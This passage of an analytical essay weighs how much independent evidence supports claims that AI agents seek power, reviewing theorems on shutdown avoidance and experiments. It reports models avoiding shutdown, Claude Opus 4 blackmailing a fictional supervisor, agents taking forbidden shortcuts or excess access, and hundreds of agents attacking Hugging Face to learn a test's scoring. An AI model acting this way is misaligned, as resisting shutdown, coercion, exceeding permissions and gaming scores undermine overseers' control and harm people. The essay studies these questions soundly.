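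The calculation is easiest to follow with a small example. Species A and B separated a million years ago, as did C and D, while the two pairs have been apart for 25 million years. Their body and brain sizes, on a scale of invented units, are 1 and 2 for A, 2 and 1 for B, 8 and 9 for C, and 9 and 8 for D. The correlation across the four species is 0.96, which looks impressive. Felsenstein assumed that traits wander at random, as Perrin's grains do, so that typical differences grow with the square root of the time since two lineages separated. Dividing each difference by its typical size puts recent and ancient differences on the same scale:

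| Comparison | Difference in body size | Difference in brain size | Typical difference | Body and brain after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B minus A | +1 | −1 | 1.4 | +0.7 and −0.7 |
| D minus C | +1 | −1 | 1.4 | +0.7 and −0.7 |
| Average of C and D, minus average of A and B | +7 | +7 | 7 | +1 and +1 |

Four species give three independent differences, and in general n species give n − 1. In two of the three differences here, the larger body goes with the smaller brain, and in the third it goes with the larger brain. Multiplying body by brain in each row gives −0.5, −0.5 and +1, which add to zero, so the correlation has disappeared.

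If species adapt almost immediately to their present surroundings, their ancestry leaves no trace and no correction is needed. Felsenstein doubted that this happens often. He also warned that, even when it does, two traits might be correlated only because both respond to the same feature of the environment.

Huey, Garland and Turelli (2019) report in *Revisiting a Key Innovation in Evolutionary Biology* that reviewers doubted anyone would have good enough family trees to use the method, and that a colleague told Huey that people like him were "killing comparative physiology". DNA sequencing later made the trees much easier to construct, though it is still hard to tell how a trait has changed along them. Biologists can now estimate how much shared ancestry matters for a particular trait, using a scale on which 0 means not at all and 1 means as much as random wandering would predict. According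 to Huey and colleagues, shared ancestry matters in the vast majority of analyses.

They also give an example of how ignoring ancestry can mislead biologists. Early researchers thought that several of the Galápagos marine iguana's physical abilities were special adaptations to diving. Other biologists later measured iguanas that don't dive and found that many of these abilities were common throughout the family.

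### How people judge dependent sources

So far, dependence has mostly reduced the value of evidence. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018), in *Integrating dependent evidence*, describe two cases where it can do the opposite. Two experts, Bailey and Campbell, investigate a plane crash that has a 50% chance of being sabotage. Working separately, each makes a mistake 20% of the time. But suppose that Bailey reads Campbell's report before writing her own. If it is right, she makes a mistake only 10% of the time, and if it is wrong, 40% of the time. The probability of sabotage is then as follows:

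| What the investigators hear | Bailey has not read Campbell's report | Bailey has read it |
|---|---|---|
| Only Bailey's report, which says sabotage | 80% | 84% |
| Both reports say sabotage | 94% | 90% |
| Bailey says sabotage and Campbell says not | 50% | 60% |

In the first row, dependence helps because Bailey's report includes some of what Campbell found. In the last row, Bailey has read Campbell's report and still disagrees, which she seldom does without good reason. Campbell is wrong about 200 of 1,000 sabotaged planes, and Bailey contradicts her on 120 of those. Campbell is right about 800 of 1,000 planes that nobody sabotaged, and Bailey wrongly contradicts her on 80 of those. The odds of sabotage after this disagreement are therefore 120 to 80. When both say sabotage, Bailey's agreement is less informative, because Campbell's report may have misled her.

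These advantages depend on the error rates. If only Bailey's report is available, reading Campbell's first makes hers more reliable only when it prevents more mistakes than it causes. The 10% and 40% are assumptions, and Pilditch and colleagues say there is no settled way to choose them. They asked 200 people to estimate both figures. With the median answers, 15% and 36%, Bailey's report would be slightly more reliable if she had read Campbell's, at 81%. With the average answers, about 21% and 38%, it would be less reliable, at 76%.

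The participants also said which version of Bailey's report supported sabotage more, or whether both supported it equally. Pilditch and colleagues checked each answer against the error rates that the participant had estimated, so unusual views about experts did not count as mistakes. Guessing would have been right 33% of the time. Participants were right 46% of the time when the reports agreed, 36% when they disagreed and 34% after a single report. They generally thought that independent reports gave more support, even when their own estimates implied the opposite.

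People may also prefer independent sources without giving their reports any more weight. In *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2025) asked 465 people to imagine investigating a warehouse fire. One expert, Eric, had reported arson. Participants could choose to hear from Robert, who had read Eric's report, or Jimmy, who hadn't. Most chose Jimmy, especially if all three experts worked for the same company and looked at the same evidence. The preference disappeared if Robert and Jimmy worked for different companies from Eric and looked at different evidence. This makes sense, since Robert then had more of his own to contribute.

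But when participants read the reports, Jimmy's changed their estimates of arson no more than Robert's did. The design may be partly responsible, because everyone read Robert's report first and then had to imagine that they hadn't. Still, the result suggests that people can recognise the better source and then fail to give its report more weight.

The case of Bailey and Campbell is easy because information passes only once and in one direction. In most groups, people talk to one another repeatedly, and each may hear the same claim from several others. In more recent work, Pilditch and colleagues argue that Bayesian networks fail to represent even small social networks of this kind, and that faster calculation would not fix this. They think only partial solutions are available for now.

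## Can agreement among theorems count as evidence?

Part of the case for power-seeking consists of mathematical proofs. A correct theorem is true whatever the world is like, so it is equally certain whether or not AI agents seek power, and its likelihood ratio is 1. This holds for a theorem about power-seeking just as it does for the theorem that the angles of a flat triangle add up to 180 degrees. Multiplying four such ratios still gives 1. If theorems can change what we should believe about real agents, they must do it differently from observations.

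### What we learn from a proof

Suppose 64 pupils entered a school table tennis tournament, and the caretaker remembers that they played 63 matches. He thinks it 50% likely that the tournament was a knockout. At first he considers 63 matches 5% likely whether or not it was a knockout, so remembering the number doesn't change his estimate. Then somebody points out that every match in a knockout eliminates one player, so 64 players need exactly 63 matches. He now considers 63 matches certain if the tournament was a knockout and still 5% likely if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 20, and his probability that it was a knockout rises to 95%.

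The proof changed his mind only because he already had an observation to apply it to. Physicists were in a similar position in 1915. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein calculated that his new theory of gravitation gives the missing amount. Physicists took this as strong support for the theory, but Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that a simple Bayesian account can't explain why. Because the observation was already known, the account treats it as certain, so it can't raise the probability of any theory.

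Daniel Garber proposed a solution in 1983. Bayesians usually assume that people know all the logical consequences of what they believe. Garber dropped this assumption and treated "this theory implies that observation" as a statement that a person can be unsure of. Learning that the statement is true can then raise the theory's probability, as it did for the caretaker.

Theorems about agents have the form "if an agent meets these assumptions, it will behave like this". What they imply about a real agent therefore depends on how likely it is to meet the assumptions:

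P(seeks power) = P(assumptions hold) × P(seeks power | they hold) + P(assumptions fail) × P(seeks power | they fail)

Suppose an observer gives some future agent a 10% chance of meeting a theorem's assumptions. Before seeing the proof, she thinks the agent is 70% likely to seek power if it meets them and 50% likely if it doesn't, so her overall estimate is 52%. If the theorem shows that every agent meeting its assumptions seeks power, the 70% becomes 100% and her overall estimate rises to 55%. The 50% stays the same, because the theorem doesn't cover agents that fail to meet its assumptions.

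Now suppose another theorem reaches the same conclusion from weaker assumptions. These hold whenever the original ones do, and the agent has a 15% chance of meeting them. The total rises to 57.5%, and the original theorem becomes redundant. If instead the two sets of assumptions could never hold together and each had a 10% chance of being met, the theorems would bring the total to 60%. A new theorem therefore adds support only if a real agent might meet its assumptions without meeting those of the theorems we already have.

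### Agreement between false models

Hardly any real agent will meet a theorem's assumptions exactly. People who cite several theorems usually hope that the conclusion also holds for agents that roughly meet them. The biologist Richard Levins gave the classic defence of this hope in 1966. All models simplify, he said, so biologists should treat the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways. If the models agree, the result probably doesn't come from any one simplification. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies", he wrote. His example was three models of evolution in an uncertain environment, which all led to the conclusion that species there will evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions.

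Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that whether agreement among models counts as evidence depends on what we know about the models. If we know that one of them is true, whatever they all imply is true. But if we know that they are all false, it is unclear why their agreement should indicate the truth. Orzack and Sober also suggested that a result might be robust because of something the models have in common rather than anything in nature.

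Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni replied in 2010 with a more modest defence, based on economics. They distinguished assumptions about the causes a model is meant to describe from assumptions that only make the mathematics manageable. Some models of why firms cluster in certain regions, for example, treat transport costs as if part of every shipment melted on the way, like an iceberg. Nobody believes this, so economists want to know whether the clustering depends on it. If they replace it with another convenient assumption and firms in the model still cluster, they can be more confident that the clustering comes from the causes in the model. Finding out whether those causes operate in real economies still requires evidence from those economies.

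Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova answered in 2011 that economists and biologists never replace all the doubtful assumptions. A family of models usually shares several, so its members are not independent, and their agreement can suggest a hypothesis but not confirm it. In the same year Wendy Parker concluded that agreement among the climate models of the time did not by itself justify much more confidence in their predictions. The models left out some of the same processes, and researchers had collected whichever models existed instead of designing a set that covered the possible errors.

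Lorenzo Casini and Jürgen Landes have since given a Bayesian defence of robustness analysis. They found that agreement among highly simplified models can confirm a hypothesis, but in some circumstances weakens the confirmation. They connected these cases with the failures of the variety-of-evidence thesis.

These positions are closer than they sound. The claim that the result comes from the iceberg assumption is a rival explanation of the kind Schupbach described. Getting the same result from a model without that assumption eliminates the explanation, but agreement among models can't rule out that the result comes from an assumption they all share.

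### Four theorems about power

*The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews results on power-seeking in AI and concludes that it is "proven or measured in the settings where proof and measurement are currently possible". The proofs it cites mostly go back to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019, final version 2021). That paper studies Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A reward function gives the reward for every state, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the most reward.

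Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or stay on and settle in the kitchen or the hall. It is very patient, so only the reward of its final state matters. If the three possible rewards are 3, 2 and 1, there are six ways to assign them. Being off gets the highest reward in two of these, and in the other four the robot does better to stay on. With nine rooms instead of two, staying on would be better in nine assignments out of ten.

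Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over the reward functions the agent might have, of how well it could do from there:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for state s, and V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting there. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to a reward one step later relative to one now. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front turns the total into an amount per step.

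If the robot is off, it collects R at every step, for a total of R/(1 − γ). Subtracting R and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives R again. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, R averages 1/2, so the robot's power when off is 1/2. In the kitchen, the robot can stay or move to the hall for good, whichever is better. The larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3, so the robot has more power there.

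Their theorem generalises the count of six assignments. Suppose one branch of a decision contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in another. Then, under certain conditions, at least as many ways of assigning the same rewards to the states favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one. For agents that care only about their long-run average reward, Turner and colleagues prove that most assignments make it best to avoid ending up in any given inescapable state. Since shutdown is often such a state in these models, they conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it best not to run into a ghost.

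They also acknowledge limits, describing an environment where seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture that optimal policies would accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but have no formal account of when seeking power in their sense disempowers others. The count also gives all assignments of rewards equal weight, although designers try to choose good ones.

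Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) removes the requirement that the agent be optimal. The paper calls a decision-making procedure retargetable if any settings that lead it to choose from a small set of outcomes can be rearranged so that it chooses from a larger set instead. If there are n such rearrangements, and they always produce different settings, then at least n times as many settings lead to a choice from the larger set as from the smaller one.

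The theorem covers some decision-makers that don't want anything. One version of Pac-Man has a dial numbered 1 to 6 and runs into the ghost only if the dial is at 1. Another picks its final outcome at random. Both "tend to seek power" in the theorem's sense. The theorem is so general partly because its conclusion is weak. It is about which outcomes are more numerous, and an agent can reach one of those outcomes without trying to.

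Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better learning methods are more retargetable. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early deep-learning method called DQN could not find its way out of the first room, so changing its rewards could not make it leave. An agent that explores further might stay for a key worth more than a sword, but leave for the sword if the rewards were swapped. Turner and Tadepalli note that their results are not a concern if an AI's aims match human interests, and don't apply if the AI isn't retargetable.

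Neither theorem covers how training shapes an agent's goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) address this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* by considering all the goals that would have produced the agent's behaviour in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that wants the coin and one that wants to reach the end behave alike until somebody moves the coin. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks one of the compatible goals at random, then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on.

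Suppose the agent's goal makes shutting down best, but the agent could instead carry on and keep returning to any one of n other states. The reward for shutdown must then be higher than the reward for any of those states. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward for any one of them produces a goal that favours carrying on, which gives n such goals. For every goal that favours shutdown there are therefore at least n that don't, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour carrying on, or 90% if n is 9.

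The swap is harmless because the agent visited none of the affected states during training, so training doesn't limit how it values them. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't get from the new situation to any state it visited in training, and that the shutdown state is also new to it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that often shut down during training.

The mathematicians Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had used a different model several years earlier, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Their model divides the universe into regions and gives the agent resources that it can spend in any of them. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final states of the regions, and it always follows the best available strategy.

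Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, perhaps the one where humans live. A "cheap lunch" is a strategy for using that region without permanently losing resources, as when solar panels eventually return the energy that went into making them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the agent starts with enough spare resources, it can add a cheap lunch to its plans without losing utility. If the extra resources would allow a better plan elsewhere, the agent has a reason to take them. They call the mathematics easy and say they did not intend the model to be surprising.

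| Theorem | The agent | What the proof shows | What it shares with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Collects the most reward possible in a finite set of states | At least as many assignments of rewards favour the branch with more options | Counts rearrangements of goals |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Makes decisions in any retargetable way | At least n times as many settings favour the larger set of outcomes | Counts rearrangements, and generalises the result for optimal agents |
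| Krakovna and Kramar | Has learned a random goal compatible with its training | At least n/(n + 1) of these goals avoid shutdown in an unfamiliar situation | Uses Turner and Tadepalli's theorem as a step in the proof |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Follows the best strategy for the sum of its values over regions | Using a region it doesn't care about need not cost it anything | Counts no rearrangements, but assumes an optimal agent, as Turner and colleagues do |

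### How many theorems are there?

Thorstad observes that most power-seeking theorems build on the model of Turner and colleagues, and that the theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares is the exception. He names three follow-ups to Turner's model, but his references list one of them, by Turner and Schneider, as a book chapter on merging with AI. The Turner who co-wrote it is a different person, so Thorstad's count is one too high.

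The table supports his point. Someone who accepts Turner and Tadepalli's theorem learns little more from the 2021 theorem about which options agents favour. Krakovna and Kramar add the new case of a trained agent, but any doubt about counting rearrangements applies to their result too. As evidence, this amounts to roughly two lines of argument, one of which has three versions.

Thorstad's sharpest objection to the counting argument uses an imaginary place called Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave, but it can move freely between many harmless states there, such as different ways of counting sheep. Suppose we offer the robot ten kinds of dream instead of a single "off" state. It could now end up in any of twelve places, and the best is a dream in ten cases out of twelve. The same reasoning that predicted that the robot would avoid shutdown now predicts that it will enter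 Dreamland and stay there for ever.

One could accept the prediction, but then the danger is easy to remove, because designers only need to tell their agents about Dreamland. Alternatively, one could say that a sensible agent would see that all the dreams are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathises with this reply, but it means we can't predict what an agent will do by counting states.

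A defender could say that agents care mainly about the outside world, which stays the same whichever dream they have, whereas a robot that stays on can change it in many ways. This seems right for many goals, but it is an extra assumption about what agents want, and the conclusion would then depend on that assumption instead of on the counting.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about a particular agent by rearranging its goals. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a possible set of values, but not necessarily one he could easily have had. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but makes him hardly any more likely to commit a crime.

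Suppose the robot's designers want it to switch off when it has finished, and training gives it this goal 90% of the time. In the other 10%, the three rewards end up in a random order. The robot avoids switching off under four of the six possible orders (67%), but this happens in only about 7% of all cases. If a company sells a million of these robots, about 67,000 would still avoid switching off. The four-sixths comes from the theorem, but the estimate depends mostly on the 90%, which only evidence about training can provide.

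Thorstad adds that avoiding shutdown is a long way from catastrophic goal pursuit. An agent could keep itself running in order to save whales.

### Starting from decision theory

Philosophers have also approached the question without modelling rewards and states. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent that has randomly chosen desires and acts rationally on them. He finds that it is biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds that such agents may favour keeping options open. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the general claim that rational agents must preserve their goals.

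These biases can conflict. Gaining power often leads to more choices later, but the route to it may be risky. Suppose an agent can either choose now between two certain outcomes or take a path that leads to a choice of three gambles, each with a 50% chance of one outcome and a 50% chance of another. All eight outcomes are different, and the agent's values for them are random numbers between 0 and 1. The path with more choices is better for only 48% of these agents. A gamble's expected value is the average of two outcomes' values, so it is very high less often than the value of a single outcome. The theorem of Turner and colleagues doesn't apply here, because a gamble is not a relabelled copy of a certain outcome. Gallow has said of decisions like this that he has "no idea which of these biases will win out".

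Tarsney starts from decision trees, which branch at the agent's choices and at chance events and end in outcomes. His agent is equally likely to have a given set of values or any rearrangement of it, and it always maximises expected utility. If one branch offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the branch extends the possibilities in every direction, as more money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival roughly fits these descriptions, since an agent that survives could always choose to do nothing.

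Few real decisions are like this, because most actions give up some possibilities to gain others. Tarsney therefore also compares branches after relabelling the outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do. The agent is then at least as likely to choose the larger branch as the smaller one, but not always more likely. This agreement with Turner and colleagues is expected, because both arguments rely on treating rearranged goals alike.

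His proof that options often can't be ranked by power rests on cases like the following. Suppose there are ten outcomes and the agent has two options. It can rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The better option depends on how easily the agent is pleased:

| The agent's values | Expected value of ruling out one outcome | Expected value of favouring one outcome |
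|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 100% | 92% |
| One outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 11% | 25% |

An easily pleased agent wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. For both agents, every way of assigning their values to the outcomes is equally likely, so knowing that goals are random in this sense doesn't tell us which option gives more useful power. Tarsney thinks power-seeking is easier to predict if agents have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome suits almost any goal.

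If we compare these results as Kuorikoski and colleagues recommend, some parts look more robust than others. The preference for having more options, other things being equal, still holds when we replace states and rewards with decision trees, but the broader claim that agents prefer power does not hold when different kinds of power compete or the route to power is risky.

### What a new theorem would have to drop

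Gallow, Tarsney and every version of the counting argument treat goals, or settings, as if they were shuffled. This is reasonable if we know nothing about an agent, but we do know something about agents that people have trained. To count as separate evidence, a theorem would need to replace the shuffling with an assumption about how training produces goals, and that assumption would need its own evidence. Krakovna and Kramar came closest, but they assumed that training reveals nothing about the agent's goals in the new situation and then shuffled those goals.

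Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't shuffle goals, but they assume that the agent is indifferent to a region, which leaves open how likely such indifference is. They also assume that the region follows fixed rules, so the people living there can't form an alliance against the agent or change their plans in anticipation of what it will do. A theorem that allowed others to respond could have a different conclusion, because the agent might then lose more than it gained by seizing resources.

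What "power" means also depends on other agents. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together, all so meek that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and none has taken it from the others. Where agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power must at least partly limit another's. None of these theorems establishes when pursuing power disempowers others, which is what people fear from AI.

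Agents may also care about how they achieve their goals. Tarsney notes that an agent might be averse to seeking power even when doing so would serve its other aims. He suspects that random agents would be as likely to find power attractive as repellent, so the tendency to seek power might survive on average. But developers don't choose such attitudes at random, and they might try to instil an aversion to power.

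The most useful new theorem would be about an agent that had often shut down on request during training. If most goals compatible with that experience still led the agent to resist shutdown in a new situation, the result could not depend on shutdown being unfamiliar. If most led it to comply, the theorem would show how much the earlier result depended on that assumption.

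## How many separate observations do AI agents supply?

Unlike the theorems, experiments on AI agents might show which goals training produces. In 2025 and 2026 researchers ran thousands of tests on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in situations where gathering resources, avoiding shutdown or gaining influence would help with a task. But these models learned from much of the same text, and researchers often reused the same scenarios. The thousands of tests may therefore amount to only a few separate observations.

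### What the experiments found

In the best-known shutdown test, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems. Partway through, they warned the models that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else. When researchers at Google DeepMind later made the instructions clearer still, three leading models stopped resisting altogether.

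Thorstad finds the first result unsurprising, because the models had a task to finish and shutdown would have interrupted it. A believer in instrumental convergence could answer that the theory predicts this reasoning. That seems right, but in this test a sentence or two of instruction was usually enough to outweigh it.

In another test, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave models fictional emails about a supervisor who planned to shut them down and was having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in up to 96% of runs, and models from many other developers sometimes behaved badly too. No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test.

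Power-seeking is much rarer in tests that resemble ordinary work. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models look after a Linux computer and complete a total of 2,800 tasks. Another AI model, acting as judge, looked for signs that they had taken resources or access they didn't need, or had concealed what they did. It flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers rejected 11 of these, leaving 40, or 1.4% of the total. The corrected rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it started on tasks that nobody had given it yet. The judge could detect power-seeking, since it caught every case when the researchers told a model to seek power.

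In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office tasks. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade, such as taking credits from another team's budget. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it in 168 runs each. If each model's 168 runs were independent, zero shortcuts would make a true rate above about 2% unlikely, but only for tasks like these seven.

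Rates also change while a model is in training. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested OLMo-3-7B-Think at sixteen stages of training. At the first stage, a judge model found reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts, such as arguments for evading shutdown, in 25% of OLMo's answers. The figure rose to 46% early in reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers in fields such as maths and coding, and ended at 12%. In a larger version of the model, it fell from 36% at the first stage to 22% at the last. More training of this kind didn't steadily increase power-seeking.

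### Seven hundred agents, one incident

In July 2026 about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If each had decided independently, this would be very strong evidence of how often such agents behave this way. But all came from one developer and were taking the same cybersecurity test. Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and gave each other assignments. By the formula for correlated errors, a correlation of just 0.1 between the agents' choices would make the 1,200 equivalent to about ten independent agents.

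The agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models. This one incident is enough to show that agents will sometimes go to great lengths for something useful. It is much weaker evidence of how common this is, or of whether agents with other tasks would do the same.

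### Runs, scenarios and judges

Separate runs can also be alike because their tasks are alike. In *Instrumental Choices*, three of the seven tasks produced 73 of the 86 shortcuts. The two Gemini models took shortcuts 14.8 percentage points more often than the other eight models. If all the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for this gap would be about 11 to 19 points. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues allowed for the similarity between runs of the same task, the interval widened to 5 to 27 points. For this comparison, the 1,680 runs provide only about as much information as 250 independent runs. Likewise, the 2,800 tasks in *SysAdmin* were the same ten, repeated in the same order, and a model did all ten in a single conversation, where it could remember the earlier ones.

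Different studies can share scenarios too. Alparslan and colleagues used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 scenarios that Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) used the same scenarios to test whether a short addition to the prompt could encourage or discourage the behaviour. If some of those scenarios strongly encourage a model to act like a villain, every study that uses them will have the same problem.

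InstrumentalEval also needs a judge to decide what counts as power-seeking. Alparslan and colleagues used two AI judges, which agreed on 69% of answers on average but only 55% at the peak. Two judges who each said yes to half the answers at random would agree on 50%, so the height of the peak is doubtful. The fall after it is better supported, since the judges agreed on 88% of the final model's answers. The only judge in *SysAdmin* was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the models tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by checking what had changed on the computer.

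Scenarios also differ in how much pressure they put on a model. *PropensityBench* (2025) applies pressure in graded levels. A deadline, for example, can be more than six months away or less than an hour, and an agent's own computing capacity can fall from nearly full to almost nothing. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that models in that test often chose high-risk tools under pressure. Graded pressure is useful for finding out what might make a model misbehave. But if researchers keep adding pressure until something happens, they will probably find some misbehaviour whether or not capable agents generally seek power, so finding it is only weak evidence that they do.

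### Do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

Testing models from several companies should help, because a quirk of one company's training can't mislead us about the others. How much it helps depends on how different the models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They did so 42% of the time in one collection of test results, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random, and 60% of the time in another collection. Models with shared characteristics agreed more often. So did more accurate models, which is awkward because people most want to learn about the most capable ones.

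Some of this agreement has nothing to do with how the models were made, because a quiz question may have one wrong answer that tempts everybody. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the other models in the group to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers are, and counts two models as unusually alike only if they agree more often than those estimates predict.

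*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.77, three models count as about 1.2 independent ones, whereas three people with a correlation of 0.2 would count as 2.1. The 0.77 figure may exaggerate how alike the models are, because an improbable event surprises even forecasters who work separately. It still suggests that asking a second company's model adds less independent evidence than one might hope.

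These studies measure factual mistakes, though, and models might vary more in their willingness to take a forbidden shortcut. They did in *Instrumental Choices*, where the rates for the ten models ranged from 0% to 17.3%. The two Gemini models had similar rates, 17.3% and 16.7%, which suggests that the developer matters a good deal. If so, the ten models, which came from at most seven developers, supply fewer than ten separate observations. The variation also makes it harder to claim that the models share a general tendency, since some of the most capable ones didn't show it.

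### Has the theory caused some of its own evidence?

Suppose a newspaper predicts a run on a bank, and the next morning a long queue of its readers forms outside. The queue is poor evidence that the bank was in trouble before the article came out. Similarly, language models learn from a large body of fiction and research about machines that seize power or refuse to be switched off, so they may behave like those machines.

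Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch. Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and only the writing about AI differed. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers replaced about 9% of the documents to remove most of the writing about AI. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

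The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. One action was misaligned but useful for many goals, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action:

| What the model read | Questions the invented documents covered | Questions they did not cover |
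|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the most direct evidence that the theory has influenced the evidence for it. Removing writing about AI lowered the rate by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. But the filter removed neutral and favourable writing about AI as well as warnings, along with stories about other sinister non-human minds. Adding more stories of bad behaviour raised the rate by only 6 points on the first set and not at all on the second.

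With only two options, a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned one half the time. The model trained on ordinary text was therefore close to chance, and the 31% in the second row does not show that models would still seek power if nobody wrote about AI. The experiment shows that writing about AI changes what models choose, but not how much power-seeking there would be without it.

The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and couldn't carry out long tasks on a computer. Tice and colleagues trained each version just once, so some of the smaller differences could be accidents of training. After all four models had the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely, the model that had read extra stories of bad behaviour chose the misaligned action less often than the one that had read ordinary text. The benefit of the good stories lasted better.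 When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read good stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one that had read ordinary text.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about blackmail. Its researchers now think the behaviour comes largely from the first stage of training, when the model learns from a huge amount of text, rather than from later training accidentally rewarding it. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". When Anthropic trained a model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

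This fall doesn't prove that the evil stories were the cause, just as aspirin relieving a headache doesn't prove that a lack of aspirin caused it. Tice and colleagues' filtering experiment is better evidence because it removed the suspected cause. Text that isn't about AI may matter too. University of California researchers found that models sometimes act to protect other models from shutdown. According to Fortune (2026), they suggested that the models may have learned this from human writing, which is full of people protecting those they love. Removing every story about robots would leave that writing in the training data.

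Models from every developer might avoid shutdown because they were trained on the same text. This possibility limits how strong their combined evidence can be. Suppose that capable agents don't generally seek power, but that there is a 50% chance that the text alone would make all the models avoid shutdown. Then the likelihood ratio in favour of a general tendency to seek power can't exceed 2, however many models we test.

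### A test that the two explanations answer differently

Imitation and instrumental reasoning predict different things about when a model should misbehave. A model that imitates stories about desperate machines should respond to drama. One that is choosing useful means should respond to whether misbehaving helps. *Instrumental Choices* included several versions of each task that varied these factors:

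| What changed | Change in how often models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| The approved route stopped working | Up 15.7 points |
| A permitted shortcut stopped being useful | Down 7.6 points |
| The task became critical | No change |
| The stakes became existential as well as critical | Down 0.5 points |

The results fit instrumental reasoning better. *SysAdmin* also supports this, because warning models that a low score would get them terminated didn't increase power-seeking overall. The AI judge flagged 1% of tasks with only the warning and 2% without it. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the warning by going back more often to tasks it had failed, to keep its score up. But a drama effect could easily have gone unnoticed, since models took the shortcut in only 4 of 210 runs of the basic version in *Instrumental Choices*.

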